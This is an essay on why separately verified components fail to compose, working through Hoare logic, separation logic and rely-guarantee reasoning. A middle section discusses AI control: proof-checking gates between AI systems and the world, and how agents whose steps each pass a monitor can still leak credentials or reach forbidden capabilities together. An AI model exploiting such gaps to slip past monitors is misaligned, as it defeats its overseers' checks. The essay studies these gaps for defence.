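# Assume-guarantee reasoning and why verified components fail to compose

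## When proofs about parts add up to a proof about the whole

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as required. A large system has too many possible behaviours to examine in one piece, so engineers divide it into parts, prove something about each part, and derive the behaviour of the whole from those results. Each proof usually shows that a part guarantees a certain behaviour as long as its surroundings meet a certain assumption.

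Problems arise in the final derivation. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, observes that reasoning from parts to whole works well for properties that need to hold most of the time, but much less well for those that must always hold. When a car fails to stop or a laptop catches fire, investigators generally find an unexpected interaction between components. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines, not the components inside them.

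### Components, traces and requirements

A component is a part of a system that engineers specify and verify separately, such as a program step, a database transaction, a software layer or an AI agent. In a lift, the door controller and the motor controller are components. A specification states precisely what a component or a system must do. The door controller's might be that the door stays shut unless the cabin is level with a floor. A state is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment. For the lift, that is the position of the cabin, whether it is moving, whether the door is open and which buttons are lit. A trace records one run as a sequence of states, such as the lift's states over one morning.

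Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) treats a trace as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of traces. If a run stops, its trace repeats the last state forever. A program has a property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. The paper then distinguishes two kinds of property.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, a lift must never move with its door open. If a trace violates a safety property, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside P for every continuation β.

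A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a library reader who requests a book and eventually gets a chance to borrow it. However long the reader has waited, the book may still come, so no finite part of a trace can refute the property. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has a continuation β for which αβ lies in P. With a deadline, as in "the book comes within a month", the requirement becomes a safety property, because once a month has passed without the book, nothing later can undo the violation.

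Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program finishes with the right answer" combines "it never finishes with a wrong answer" and "it finishes". Proving safety requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. Liveness proofs instead use a well-foundedness argument, typically a quantity that falls with each step and cannot fall for ever. Two safety properties combined are again a safety property, but two liveness properties can contradict each other. "The light eventually stays on for good" and "the light eventually stays off for good" are each achievable from any point, yet no trace satisfies both.

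Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a system that does nothing never does anything bad. A lift that never moves is safe in this sense, and so is a checker that blocks every payment. Some requirements, such as secrecy, concern the whole set of traces rather than single traces. Computer scientists call these hyperproperties.

### Combining components

Components can run in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, the second component starts in the state where the first stopped, and the combined trace is the first trace followed by the second.

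When two components run in parallel, their steps interleave, and each component is part of the other's environment. Two components that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a proof about the combination has to cover all of them.

Suppose a system with specification Φ is built from components M₁, …, Mₙ with specifications φ₁, …, φₙ, and we have proved that each Mᵢ meets φᵢ. The central question is under what extra conditions the combination of M₁, …, Mₙ meets Φ.

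Φ holds for the whole system if each φᵢ stays true when Mᵢ runs with the other components instead of alone, and if the φᵢ together imply Φ. The separate proofs do not establish either condition.

### Two payments from one account

An AI agent can make payments from an account that holds 100, subject to the safety property that it never overdraws the account. The agent proposes two payments of 60. A checker examines each payment against the opening balance of 100 and certifies that the payment, made from that balance, would not overdraw the account.

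Both certificates are true, but the two components are not safe together. The certificates contain no arithmetic mistakes, and a better proof checker would still accept them.

### A gate between the AI and the world

Certificates for single actions matter because a family of proposals for controlling advanced AI relies on them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can expose faults in an AI system but cannot show that none remain. They ask for a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which supplies a proof certificate that others can audit. ("Safety" here is broader than in Alpern and Schneider, and covers the most important requirements of any kind.) The verifier has to approve any output before it can affect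 the world. It therefore serves as a gate, which is a checker between an AI system and the world that allows, alters or blocks each proposed action.

This approach is attractive because nobody needs to understand the neural network. Even if no one can follow how a model arrived at a plan, the plan can come with a proof that a short, trusted program checks. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the verifier and the world model together establish that an output satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds regardless of what produced the output.

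Their formal definition, however, concerns a policy rather than single outputs. A policy is a function that takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to a policy together with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. A proof about a policy covers every sequence of actions the policy can produce, so a proof that the agent's policy never overdraws the account would cover both payments.

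Such proofs are hard to get for long periods, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to shorten the periods. An operator can deploy a verified output for a limited time, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the system passes verification again. Shorter periods make each proof easier but create more joins between one proof and the next. A gate that certifies one action at a time has a join after every action, and the two payments go wrong at one of these joins.

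Even when a proof is complete, its guarantee about the real world weakens as the number of steps grows. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe in the model for n steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one percent, this lower bound is about 37 percent for a hundred steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues call compositional reasoning a crucial principle. Engineers divide what they must prove about the system into obligations on its components, and they can divide it across space, time or both. One obstacle they name is that some AI components have no formal specification, so someone must infer one before the proof can be divided. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise lists compositional verification, from the hardware level upward, among the research directions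 for guaranteed safety.

The best-funded attempt to build the gate, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would check proof certificates before an autonomous system began operating, in settings such as balancing an electricity grid. Current evaluations test whether an answer is unsafe, but Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of an unsafe trajectory that would hold for every plausible starting condition.

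In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this workflow because general-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In the rewritten thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18m set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof, and judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. According to ARIA's public programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, a planned second round of cyber-physical applications will not go ahead. The £59m programme, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22m. Their targets include software that contains AI agents.

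The gate is therefore still a research aim, and the agency has postponed the demonstration meant to justify it. The plan still includes composition. The modelling languages Ammann describes are meant to include operators for combining models and a library of results on when combining them is sound.

### Agents that pass every check

Researchers who monitor AI agents have encountered less tidy versions of the two-payments problem. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines the problem as one in which every action in a trace counts as safe in its immediate context, but the trace as a whole violates a safety property. For example, reading an internal document and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email can leak them.

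Judging the whole trace helps only if the judgement comes in time. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 multi-turn agent runs, argues that both usual methods fall short, because checks on single steps miss risk that builds up and checks on whole runs usually finish after the run has ended. A gate has to decide during the run, when it has only a finite part of the trace. That can be enough to catch a violation of a safety property, which always shows up in a finite part, but never a violation of a liveness property.

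Some of the gap can be closed in practice. *SciTrace* (2026), a framework for AI agents that do scientific work, assesses chains of tool calls together. On a benchmark, it detected 78.8 percent of the dangerous combinations that single-step monitors had missed. About a fifth still got through, and a proof would have to exclude them all.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) also describes this failure mathematically. It models agents as sets of capabilities, with rules by which several capabilities together produce a new one. If one agent holds u₁, another holds u₂, and a rule combines u₁ and u₂ into a forbidden capability f, the two agents can reach f together even though neither can alone. In a sample of 900 recorded tool-using runs, 42.6 percent contained a joint dependency of this kind. This figure measures how often the precondition for such a failure is present, but gives little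 indication of how often a failure follows.

Spera grants that the phenomenon is old, and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. The stronger claim, that no improvement in component design can repair the failure, seems to me to depend on what a component's specification may cover. Spera is right if it covers only what an agent can reach by itself. But the claim may not hold for the specifications used in assume-guarantee reasoning, which also restrict what the agent may accept from others.

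In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) also conclude that agents proved safe individually can be unsafe as a group, but their main result is about a single agent. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever halts, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program requires predicting whether the harmless one halts, which no algorithm can do in general. If memory and running time are bounded, the question is decidable but still intractable in the worst case.

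This rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible agent, but not proofs about particular agents. A gate that blocks whatever arrives without a proof doesn't have to settle the general question, though it also blocks some harmless actions.

### Why true certificates fail to add up

The failures have a handful of causes:

- A missing link between steps: the proof of one step starts from a state that the step before it need not leave behind.
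- Interference: while one component is working, another changes the data on which its proof relies.
- Circular dependence: the proof for the lift's door takes for granted that the motor behaves, the proof for the motor takes for granted that the door does, and nothing establishes either to begin with.
- Properties that belong to no part: the requirement concerns the system as a whole, and no set of separate checks on the components amounts to a check of it.
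- Accumulation: each step spends a little of a budget or adds a small risk, and the total passes a limit that no single step comes near.
- Assumptions nobody wrote down: a proof is valid only under conditions that its authors never stated, and the finished system does not meet them.

One accident can have more than one of these causes. If the two payments go out one after the other, a link is missing between them. If they go out together, they interfere. In both cases, they draw on the same budget.

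Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find, because a component can work for years before its surroundings violate one. Rushby shows how easy they are to miss even in a simple design, the self-checking pair. Two identical processors perform the same calculation, and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ. The obvious weakness is that both processors might fail in the same way. Rushby used an automated search to look for other cases in which the pair delivers a wrong result, added an assumption to exclude each one, and repeated the search until the proof succeeded.

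The proof required four assumptions. In one of the cases they exclude, both processors work correctly, but the part that distributes the input sends a different wrong value to each. The calculation happens to give the same result for both values, so the checker passes the wrong answer on. A small design change removes this case by having each processor send the checker its input along with its result, so that the checker can detect that the inputs differ.

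## Steps run one after another and the assertion that joins them

A missing link between steps is easiest to study when nothing else is running. In 1949, Alan Turing suggested that programmers make "definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program would follow. An assertion is a statement about the state at one point in a program, such as "the balance is at least 60". Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the idea from Turing to Robert Floyd, who made it a formal method for flowcharts, and then to Tony Hoare, who gave rules for programs written as text. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) contains the rule for joining two proofs about consecutive steps.

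### Hoare's rules

The basic statement of Hoare logic is the triple {P} S {Q}. It means that if P holds before S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A payment of 60 is the step balance := balance − 60, which subtracts 60 from the old balance and stores the result as the new one. The certificate that it does not overdraw the account is the triple

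{balance ≥ 60} pay 60 {balance ≥ 0}

A triple is true of any step S that never finishes, because the condition "and S finishes" then fails. The triple therefore expresses a safety property, and termination needs a separate proof.

The assignment axiom covers steps that store a value:

{P[x := t]} x := t {P}

Here P[x := t] is the assertion P with the expression t in place of x. Whatever should be true of x after the step must be true of t before it. For the payment, P is "balance ≥ 0". Replacing balance with balance − 60 gives balance − 60 ≥ 0, which is the same as balance ≥ 60.

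The rule of consequence allows a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition, where an assertion is stronger than any other assertion it implies. A balance of exactly 100 implies a balance of at least 60, so {balance = 100} pay 60 {balance ≥ 0} is also true. The checker issued this certificate for each of the agent's two payments.

The rule of composition lets us infer {P} S; T {R} from {P} S {Q} and {Q} T {R}, where S; T means that S runs first and T second. Q is the intermediate assertion, which S establishes and T needs. Hoare requires the result of the first part to be "identical with" the precondition of the second.

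When different people verify two steps at different times, the first step's postcondition will rarely be identical to the second step's precondition. Suppose they have proved {P} S {Q₁} and {Q₂} T {R}. The rule of consequence lets us join these proofs if Q₁ implies Q₂, but neither proof contains that implication, so it must be proved separately.

Hoare also warned that a proof about a program relies on the arithmetic of the machine that runs it. When a result is too large to store, a computer may stop, keep the largest number it can hold, or wrap round to zero. A program that is correct on one machine can therefore fail on another. If a proof depends on one of these behaviours, Hoare wanted that behaviour listed among the program's preconditions.

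### The two payments worked through

For the two payments, Q₁ is "balance ≥ 0" and Q₂ is "balance ≥ 60". Q₁ does not imply Q₂, because a balance of 40 satisfies only Q₁. The first payment leaves exactly this balance when the account opens with 100. The second certificate is still true, but it covers only balances of at least 60. From a balance of 40, the second payment leads to −20.

A more exact proof would not make this pair compose, because the most precise postcondition for the first payment is "balance = 40" and the second payment needs 60.

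Now suppose the account opens with 150. It can cover both payments, and the balance goes from 150 to 90 to 30. The original certificates still do not join, because the first guarantees only that the balance stays at or above 0. A more informative triple for the same payment, {balance ≥ 120} pay 60 {balance ≥ 60}, joins with the second certificate. So when two certificates do not join, the sequence may be unsafe, or it may be safe and the certificates may leave out too much information.

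Edsger Dijkstra found a way to calculate what a sequence needs. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defines the weakest precondition wp(S, R) as the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. Hoare's preconditions are sufficient for the right result if the program finishes. Dijkstra's are also necessary, and they include termination. Two of the rules are:

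wp(x := t, R) = R[x := t]

wp(S; T, R) = wp(S, wp(T, R))

The calculation starts from the end of the sequence and works backwards:

wp(pay 60, balance ≥ 0) = (balance − 60 ≥ 0) = (balance ≥ 60)

wp(pay 60, balance ≥ 60) = (balance − 60 ≥ 60) = (balance ≥ 120)

The two payments together are safe exactly when the account opens with at least 120. The calculation also produces the intermediate assertion, "balance ≥ 60". Ten such payments would need 600. Type systems that count resources can do this kind of bookkeeping.

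Working backwards requires knowing the whole sequence in advance. Someone who knows only about the first payment would calculate the weakest precondition as a balance of 60, which is enough for one payment but not for two. A gate that certifies an agent's actions one at a time has the same problem whenever the agent decides its next action as it goes.

### When every step preserves the same invariant

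Local proofs compose, even without knowledge of later steps, if every step preserves the same invariant. Suppose {I} S {I} is true for every step S that the agent can take. Then the invariant I can serve as the intermediate assertion at every join. If I holds at the start, it also holds at the end, regardless of the number and order of steps.

Hoare's rule for loops uses the same idea. A loop "while B do S" tests the condition B, runs S if B is true, and repeats until B is false. If {P ∧ B} S {P} is true, then so is {P} while B do S {P ∧ ¬B}, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0. While y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant P is x = r + y·q. To divide 17 by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and r + 5q is 17 at each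 stage. When the loop stops, r is less than 5, so the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2.

The plain payment does not preserve "balance ≥ 0", since it turns 40 into −20. A payment that pays 60 only if balance ≥ 60 does preserve it. If the test succeeds, the new balance is at least 0, and if it fails, the balance stays as it was. With an opening balance of 100, the first payment goes through and the second does not. Having the gate test the current balance instead of the opening one fixes the problem, as long as nothing else changes the balance between the test and the payment. That is no longer certain once other steps run at the same time.

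This invariant rules out an overdraft, but the agent may still be unable to make the second payment. If the payments are for a flight and a hotel, it could pay for the flight and then not have enough left for the hotel. To avoid that, the agent has to check before the first payment that the balance is at least 120, which is the weakest precondition of the two payments together.

### Why the obvious rule is often not an invariant

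A rule can hold in every state a system reaches and still not be provable step by step. Suppose payments now happen in two stages, with the agent placing an order and the bank settling it later. Let "pending" be the total of all unsettled orders. The agent can order a payment of 60 only if balance − pending ≥ 60, and the order adds 60 to pending. Settlement subtracts pending from the balance and resets pending to 0.

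If the account starts with a balance of 100 and nothing pending, it never goes into overdraft. But a proof that every step preserves "balance ≥ 0" fails at settlement. A state with a balance of 40 and 60 pending satisfies the assertion, and settlement turns the balance into −20. The system never reaches such a state, but the proof has to cover it because the assertion doesn't exclude it.

The solution is to prove the stronger assertion 0 ≤ pending ≤ balance, which excludes the troublesome state. Both steps preserve it. An order adds 60 to pending only when the balance exceeds pending by at least 60, so pending stays within the balance. Settlement subtracts pending from the balance, which leaves at least 0, and then sets pending to 0. The stronger assertion implies the original rule, so that rule holds too.

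Proving that Hoare's division program terminates requires similar treatment. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 forever. To prove that the loop stops, Apt and Olderog require y to be positive at the start and strengthen the invariant to include r ≥ 0 and y > 0. Then r falls with every pass and cannot fall below 0.

Finding the right strengthening is hard. Dijkstra thought that designing an if-statement had become fairly routine, but that a loop still required "the invention" of an invariant. Weakest preconditions provide an invariant in principle, but Apt and Olderog consider the resulting formulas too unnatural to be of much use. Computer scientists have since developed ways to construct some invariants automatically.

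Invariants can grow quickly in programs that rearrange data in memory. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic* (2002), considers a program that reverses a linked list, in which each item stores a value and the address of the next item. The program goes through the list, changing each link to point to the previous item. Partway through, there are two lists, one already reversed and one the program has yet to reach. The obvious invariant is that the two lists together still contain the original sequence, in the appropriate order.

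This invariant is too weak. If the two lists share an item, reversing a link in one damages the other, so the invariant must also state that they share no items. If another part of the system uses a third list, the invariant needs another clause stating that this list is separate from the other two, even though the reversal doesn't involve it.

### What a step leaves alone

The third list is an example of the frame problem. In Jensen's thesis *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic* (2014), the difficulty with programs that share data through pointers is knowing which data they leave unmodified as well as which they change. A triple describes only what its assertions mention. Apt and Olderog give the example {true} S {z = x + y}, which looks like a specification for a program that adds x and y, but a program that sets x, y and z to 0 also satisfies it.

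The payment certificate has the same weakness. The triple {balance ≥ 60} S {balance ≥ 0} holds for a step that sends away the entire balance, because 0 ≥ 0. It also holds for a step that pays 60 and deletes the list of approved payees. If the next step's proof assumes that list is intact, the payment certificate can't justify the assumption.

For simple variables, an old rule lets us carry a fact R across a step S that does not affect it. If S changes no variable in R, then from {P} S {Q} we can infer {P ∧ R} S {Q ∧ R}. Reynolds calls this rule vital for scaling proofs up, but shows that it fails once two names can refer to the same place in memory. Suppose a step writes 4 into the memory cell at address x, and R is "the cell at address y holds 3". The step does not change the variable y, so the rule would let us keep R. But if x and y are the same address, the cell at y now holds 4 and R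 is false.

Separation logic, which Reynolds developed with Peter O'Hearn and others, adds a new way to combine assertions. P ∗ Q means that the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, with P true of one part and Q true of the other. O'Hearn's frame rule then replaces the old one:

From {P} S {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R}, provided that S modifies no variable that occurs free in R.

(A variable occurs free if no quantifier such as "for all" governs it.) As an example, let x and y be the addresses of two account balances. Write x ↦ 100 for "the memory consists of one cell, at address x, which holds 100", and [x] := 40 for the step that stores 40 in that cell. The proof about this step mentions only one account:

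{x ↦ 100} [x] := 40 {x ↦ 40}

The frame rule extends it to both:

{x ↦ 100 ∗ y ↦ 100} [x] := 40 {x ↦ 40 ∗ y ↦ 100}

If x and y are the same address, the new precondition is false, because one cell cannot be in two separate parts of memory. The precondition therefore rules out the case that broke the old rule.

The side condition is necessary because a step can change what a name refers to without changing the data it referred to. Suppose the step stores 40 at x and then sets y := x. It writes only to the cell at x, so the account that y used to refer to still holds 100. But y now refers to the account at x, which holds 40, so "y ↦ 100" is false.

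The frame rule is sound because triples in separation logic are stricter than Hoare's. If S could access an existing cell that the precondition does not cover, the triple is false. A proof of {P} S {Q} therefore shows that S can run with only the memory that P describes, plus any new cells it creates. S behaves the same when more memory is added, and leaves that memory unchanged. O'Hearn's *Separation Logic* (2019) calls the resources that a component accesses its footprint, and credits the frame rule with making proofs scale, because each proof can deal with only one footprint.

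The frame rule helps less when components share data. Two payments from the same account have the same footprint, so the rule cannot separate them, and they still need an intermediate assertion about the balance. Reynolds describes a subtler case, in which a procedure copies a tree one branch at a time and the branches may share cells. The procedure's original specification requires a correct copy but allows the procedure to rearrange the source tree's cells, so copying the left branch might spoil the right one. Reynolds repairs the proof by strengthening the specification to require that any property the existing memory had before the call still holds afterwards.

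### Whether a joining assertion always exists

*Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (Cook, 1978) showed that if a sequence is safe, there is always an intermediate assertion that proves it, provided the assertion language meets two conditions.

The assertion language must be expressive, meaning that for every precondition P and program S, it contains a formula that is true of exactly the states in which S can finish after starting from a state that satisfies P. There must also be a proof system that proves every true formula of the assertion language. Cook proved that, under these conditions, Hoare-style rules can prove every true triple about programs in his language, which has loops and procedures but no recursion.

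Suppose {P} S; T {R} is true, and let Q be the formula for the states in which S can finish when it starts in a state that satisfies P. Then {P} S {Q} is true by definition. {Q} T {R} is also true, because T can start in any state that S can finish in, and from there it can finish only in a state that satisfies R. Both triples concern shorter programs, so the same reasoning applies to each. For the two payments with an opening balance of at least 120, Q is "balance ≥ 60", the same assertion that Dijkstra's method produced.

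The expressiveness requirement rules out some assertion languages. Cook shows that ordinary arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, is expressive, but arithmetic with addition alone is not. A loop can multiply two numbers by repeated addition, but no formula that uses only addition can describe the result. A proof about such a loop might therefore need an intermediate assertion that the language cannot express.

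A complete proof system is even harder to achieve. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply proves all the truths of ordinary arithmetic. Computer scientists therefore call Cook's result relative completeness, because the rules for programs fail to prove a true triple only when the proof needs a mathematical truth that the underlying system cannot prove. No other set of rules can avoid this limit, since the triple {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never halts. A method that could prove every true triple would also identify every program that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

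If a sequence of steps is safe and the assertion language is expressive, a suitable assertion exists to join the steps. So when true certificates for the steps fail to prove the sequence safe, a missing proof rule is never the reason. The certificates may leave the assertion out, or nobody may have found it yet.

Cook's own proof had a gap. Apt and Olderog explain that in his original model of how programs run, a new local variable received the value left by the previous one. Suppose one block of code creates a variable x, sets it to 1 and ends. The next block creates its own x, gives it no value and copies it into y. In Cook's model, y always ended up as 1, but the rules could not prove it, so the completeness theorem was false as stated. Cook published a correction in 1981 with two possible repairs. One gives every new variable a storage place that the program has not used before, and the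 other starts every new variable at the same fixed value.

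## Interference between steps that run at the same time

Joining two proofs in sequence is safe only if nothing else changes the data in between. When two processes run at the same time, either can change data that the other's proof relies on. (A process here is any component that runs alongside others. Programmers also call it a thread.)

Two processes each run x := x + 1 once on a shared variable x that starts at 0. For each process alone, {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1} is true. If each assignment runs as one indivisible step, the second changes x from 1 to 2, so x = 1 is false when both processes finish, even though each had a correct proof of it.

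Real machines usually read x first and write the new value later. If both copies read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and one increment is lost.

The same thing can happen to a gate that checks the balance before each payment. The agent's two payments can both pass the check before either takes any money, and together they overdraw the account.

### Checking every step against every assertion

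Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, extended Hoare logic to programs like these. Their method begins with a separate proof of each process, as if it ran alone. The prover records this proof as a proof outline, which is the program text with an assertion before every step and one at the end. Then the prover takes every step T of one process and every assertion R in the other's outline, and shows that

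{R ∧ pre(T)} T {R}

where pre(T) is the assertion just before T. In words, T cannot make R false. If every such triple is true in both directions, the proofs are interference-free. The parallel program then has all the preconditions together as its precondition and all the postconditions together as its postcondition.

The method removes the need to imagine how two runs interleave. Two processes of ten steps each require only 220 checks, because each of the 20 steps is checked against the other process's 11 assertions.

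For the two increments, the check fails at the precondition, since either step turns x = 0 into x = 1. A failed check means that the program is wrong or that the proof is inadequate, and weaker assertions sometimes rescue the proof. Owicki and Gries show this with x := x + 1 and x := x + 2, each indivisible and started at x = 0:

| Step | Assertion before | Assertion after |
|---|---|---|
| x := x + 1 | x = 0 or x = 2 | x = 1 or x = 3 |
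| x := x + 2 | x = 0 or x = 1 | x = 2 or x = 3 |

Each precondition now allows that the other process may have already run. The proofs are interference-free, and 3 is the only value that satisfies both final assertions.

### Why the proofs need extra variables

Weakening the assertions does not work for two equal increments, because an assertion about x alone cannot record which processes have already run. Both preconditions must allow x = 0, the starting value, and x = 1, in case the other process has already run. But a step from x = 1 leads to 2, so to pass the check, the preconditions must also allow 2, then 3, and so on. The final assertions then allow every value from 1 upwards.

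Owicki and Gries add auxiliary variables, which exist only for the proof. Let a and b start at 0. The first process sets a to 1 in the same indivisible step as its increment, and the second does the same with b:

{a = 0 ∧ x = a + b} x, a := x + 1, 1 {a = 1 ∧ x = a + b}

{b = 0 ∧ x = a + b} x, b := x + 1, 1 {b = 1 ∧ x = a + b}

The second process never changes a, and it preserves x = a + b, so it cannot falsify either assertion in the first proof. The same is true with the two processes swapped. At the end a and b are both 1, so x is 2. Since a and b appear only in assignments to a and b, they cannot affect x, and we can use a further rule to delete them and keep the result.

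Leslie Lamport independently developed an essentially equivalent method. *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control* replaces auxiliary variables with assertions that directly specify where another process is in its code.

The interference check has to cover every assertion in a proof, including those used to prove termination. Apt and Olderog describe a parallel program that runs forever, although Owicki and Gries's original termination rule can be used to "prove" that it stops. The rule required a quantity that decreases with each pass through a loop, but it did not require an interference check on the assertions used to show that decrease.

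### Components with the same triple can interfere differently

The method is not compositional because it needs the code of every process. The triples for the processes do not determine whether the processes work together. For example, a process that runs x := x + 2 in one step and a process that runs x := x + 1 twice both take x from n to n + 2, so they satisfy the same triples about x. If another process runs alongside either one and its proof requires x to be even, the single step leaves that proof valid, but the two increments make x odd for a moment and can invalidate it.

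Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, objected to the method on practical grounds, because checking for interference after the processes are complete can expose a mistaken assumption on which a lot of work already depends. Jones wanted each specification to state the interference in advance so that different people could develop the processes independently.

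### Rely and guarantee conditions

Jones adds two conditions to a specification. The rely condition R limits what other processes may do while the specified process runs, and the guarantee condition G limits what that process may do to them. Both conditions relate the state before a step to the state after it. If x′ is the value of x after a step, then x′ = x means that the step does not change x, and x′ ≤ x means that it does not increase x.

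In Apt and Olderog's notation, the full specification is

⟨R, G⟩ : {P} S {Q}

The precondition P and the rely R are assumptions. If P holds at the start and every step by others satisfies R, then every step of S must satisfy G, and Q must hold if S finishes.

The proof of S can use only assertions that are stable under R. An assertion P is stable under R if, whenever P is true of a state s and R allows a step from s to s′, P is also true of s′. *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (2021) gives this as R(P) ⊆ P, where R(P) is the set of states reachable from P in one step of R. For example, "x ≥ 5" is stable under x′ ≥ x, but "x = 5" is not.

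Suppose we have proved ⟨R₁, G₁⟩ : {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and ⟨R₂, G₂⟩ : {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, and that R describes the steps of everything outside the pair. The parallel rule gives

⟨R, G₁ ∨ G₂⟩ : {P₁ ∧ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∧ Q₂}

provided that R ∨ G₂ implies R₁, and R ∨ G₁ implies R₂. Each process must tolerate whatever its partner or the outside world may do. The two processes depend on each other here, but the reasoning is not circular, because each owes its guarantee only while all earlier steps by others have satisfied its rely.

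For the two increments, the conditions are:

- R₁ and G₂: a′ = a, and if x = a + b, then x′ = a′ + b′.
- R₂ and G₁: b′ = b, and if x = a + b, then x′ = a′ + b′.

The assertions in the first proof are stable under R₁, and those in the second under R₂. If nothing outside the pair changes x, a or b, the rule applies and again gives x = 2. This time neither proof refers to the other's code, so we can replace the second process with any other that meets the same specification.

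The rule also shows why the two payments interfere. A process that tests the balance and then pays needs "balance ≥ 60" to stay true between the two steps. That assertion is stable if other processes never lower the balance, so a deposit can safely run alongside a payment. A second payment lowers the balance, so it cannot guarantee what the first relies on.

One fix is to make the test and the payment a single indivisible step. Each payment can then rely on and guarantee the same condition: if balance ≥ 0, then balance′ ≥ 0. Any number of these payments can therefore run at the same time. *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) contains the general law, the parallel counterpart of a shared invariant for sequential steps.

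Rules for single processes also need revision. According to *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (Hayes, Meinicke and Jones, 2025), Hoare's loop rule fails because another process can break the invariant, raise the quantity that was supposed to fall, or change the loop's condition just after the loop tests it. Most rely-guarantee systems assume that expressions evaluate in one indivisible step, which real programming languages do not ensure. Hayes and colleagues give rules that drop this assumption, and have checked the proofs by machine.

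### Ownership instead of interference

If two processes use separate data, there is no need to describe their interference. Hoare gave a rule for this case in the early 1970s, which required that neither process change any variable the other uses. That condition is not enough for programs that reach data through addresses, because different names can refer to the same memory cell.

Concurrent separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn introduced, handles them with the separating conjunction ∗:

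From {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, infer {P₁ ∗ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}.

The ∗ gives each process its own part of the memory. A process may access only cells it owns, so neither can invalidate the other's proof, and no interference check is needed. Like the frame rule, this rule lets each proof mention only the memory that its own component uses.

Payments from two different accounts fit the rule directly, but two payments from one account do not.

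*A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic* (Vafeiadis and Parkinson, 2007) compares the two approaches on parallel quicksort, which splits an array into two segments and sorts them at the same time. A rely-guarantee proof must state that each call changes nothing outside its own segment and relies on others to leave that segment alone. In separation logic, the ∗ between the segments already covers both conditions.

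Processes that share data can take turns owning it. Suppose a lock protects a bank account, with the invariant "balance ≥ 0". A process that acquires the lock also acquires the account, and can then check the balance and make a payment as if it were running alone. It must restore the invariant before it releases the lock and the account.

Invariants are awkward when a proof depends on how data changes. Jones's example is a search for the first entry in an array that passes a test. Several processes search different parts of the array and share a number t, which starts just beyond the end of the array and records the lowest successful position found so far. Each process relies on the others never to raise t, and guarantees to change t only by lowering it to a successful position. Once a process has ensured that t is no higher than any successful position in its own part, this stays true because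 t can only fall. When all the processes finish, t is the answer. To express that t only falls, an invariant about single states needs auxiliary variables that record earlier values.

As a rule of thumb, O'Hearn suggested separation logic for programs without races and rely-guarantee for "racy" ones. A race occurs when processes access the same data at the same time without coordination and at least one of them writes. Hayes and colleagues call the distinction superficially true, but point out that rely-guarantee can also help design a program that avoids races. They cite a development of Hugo Simpson's "four-slot" mechanism, which passes data between two processes through four storage slots. While the design is still abstract, the rely and guarantee conditions specify what must be true for the processes never to access the same slot at the same time.

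### Logics that combine the two

Many programs have both private and shared data. Vafeiadis and Parkinson's combined logic uses separation logic for each process's private memory and rely-guarantee conditions for the shared memory. Its parallel rule is the rely-guarantee rule with ∗ in place of ∧ in the preconditions and postconditions. With no private memory, this rule becomes the ordinary rely-guarantee rule, and with no shared memory, it becomes the separation rule above. Data can move between private and shared memory during a run. Vafeiadis and Parkinson used the logic to verify a linked list that several processes modify at once, including the step that frees the memory of deleted items.

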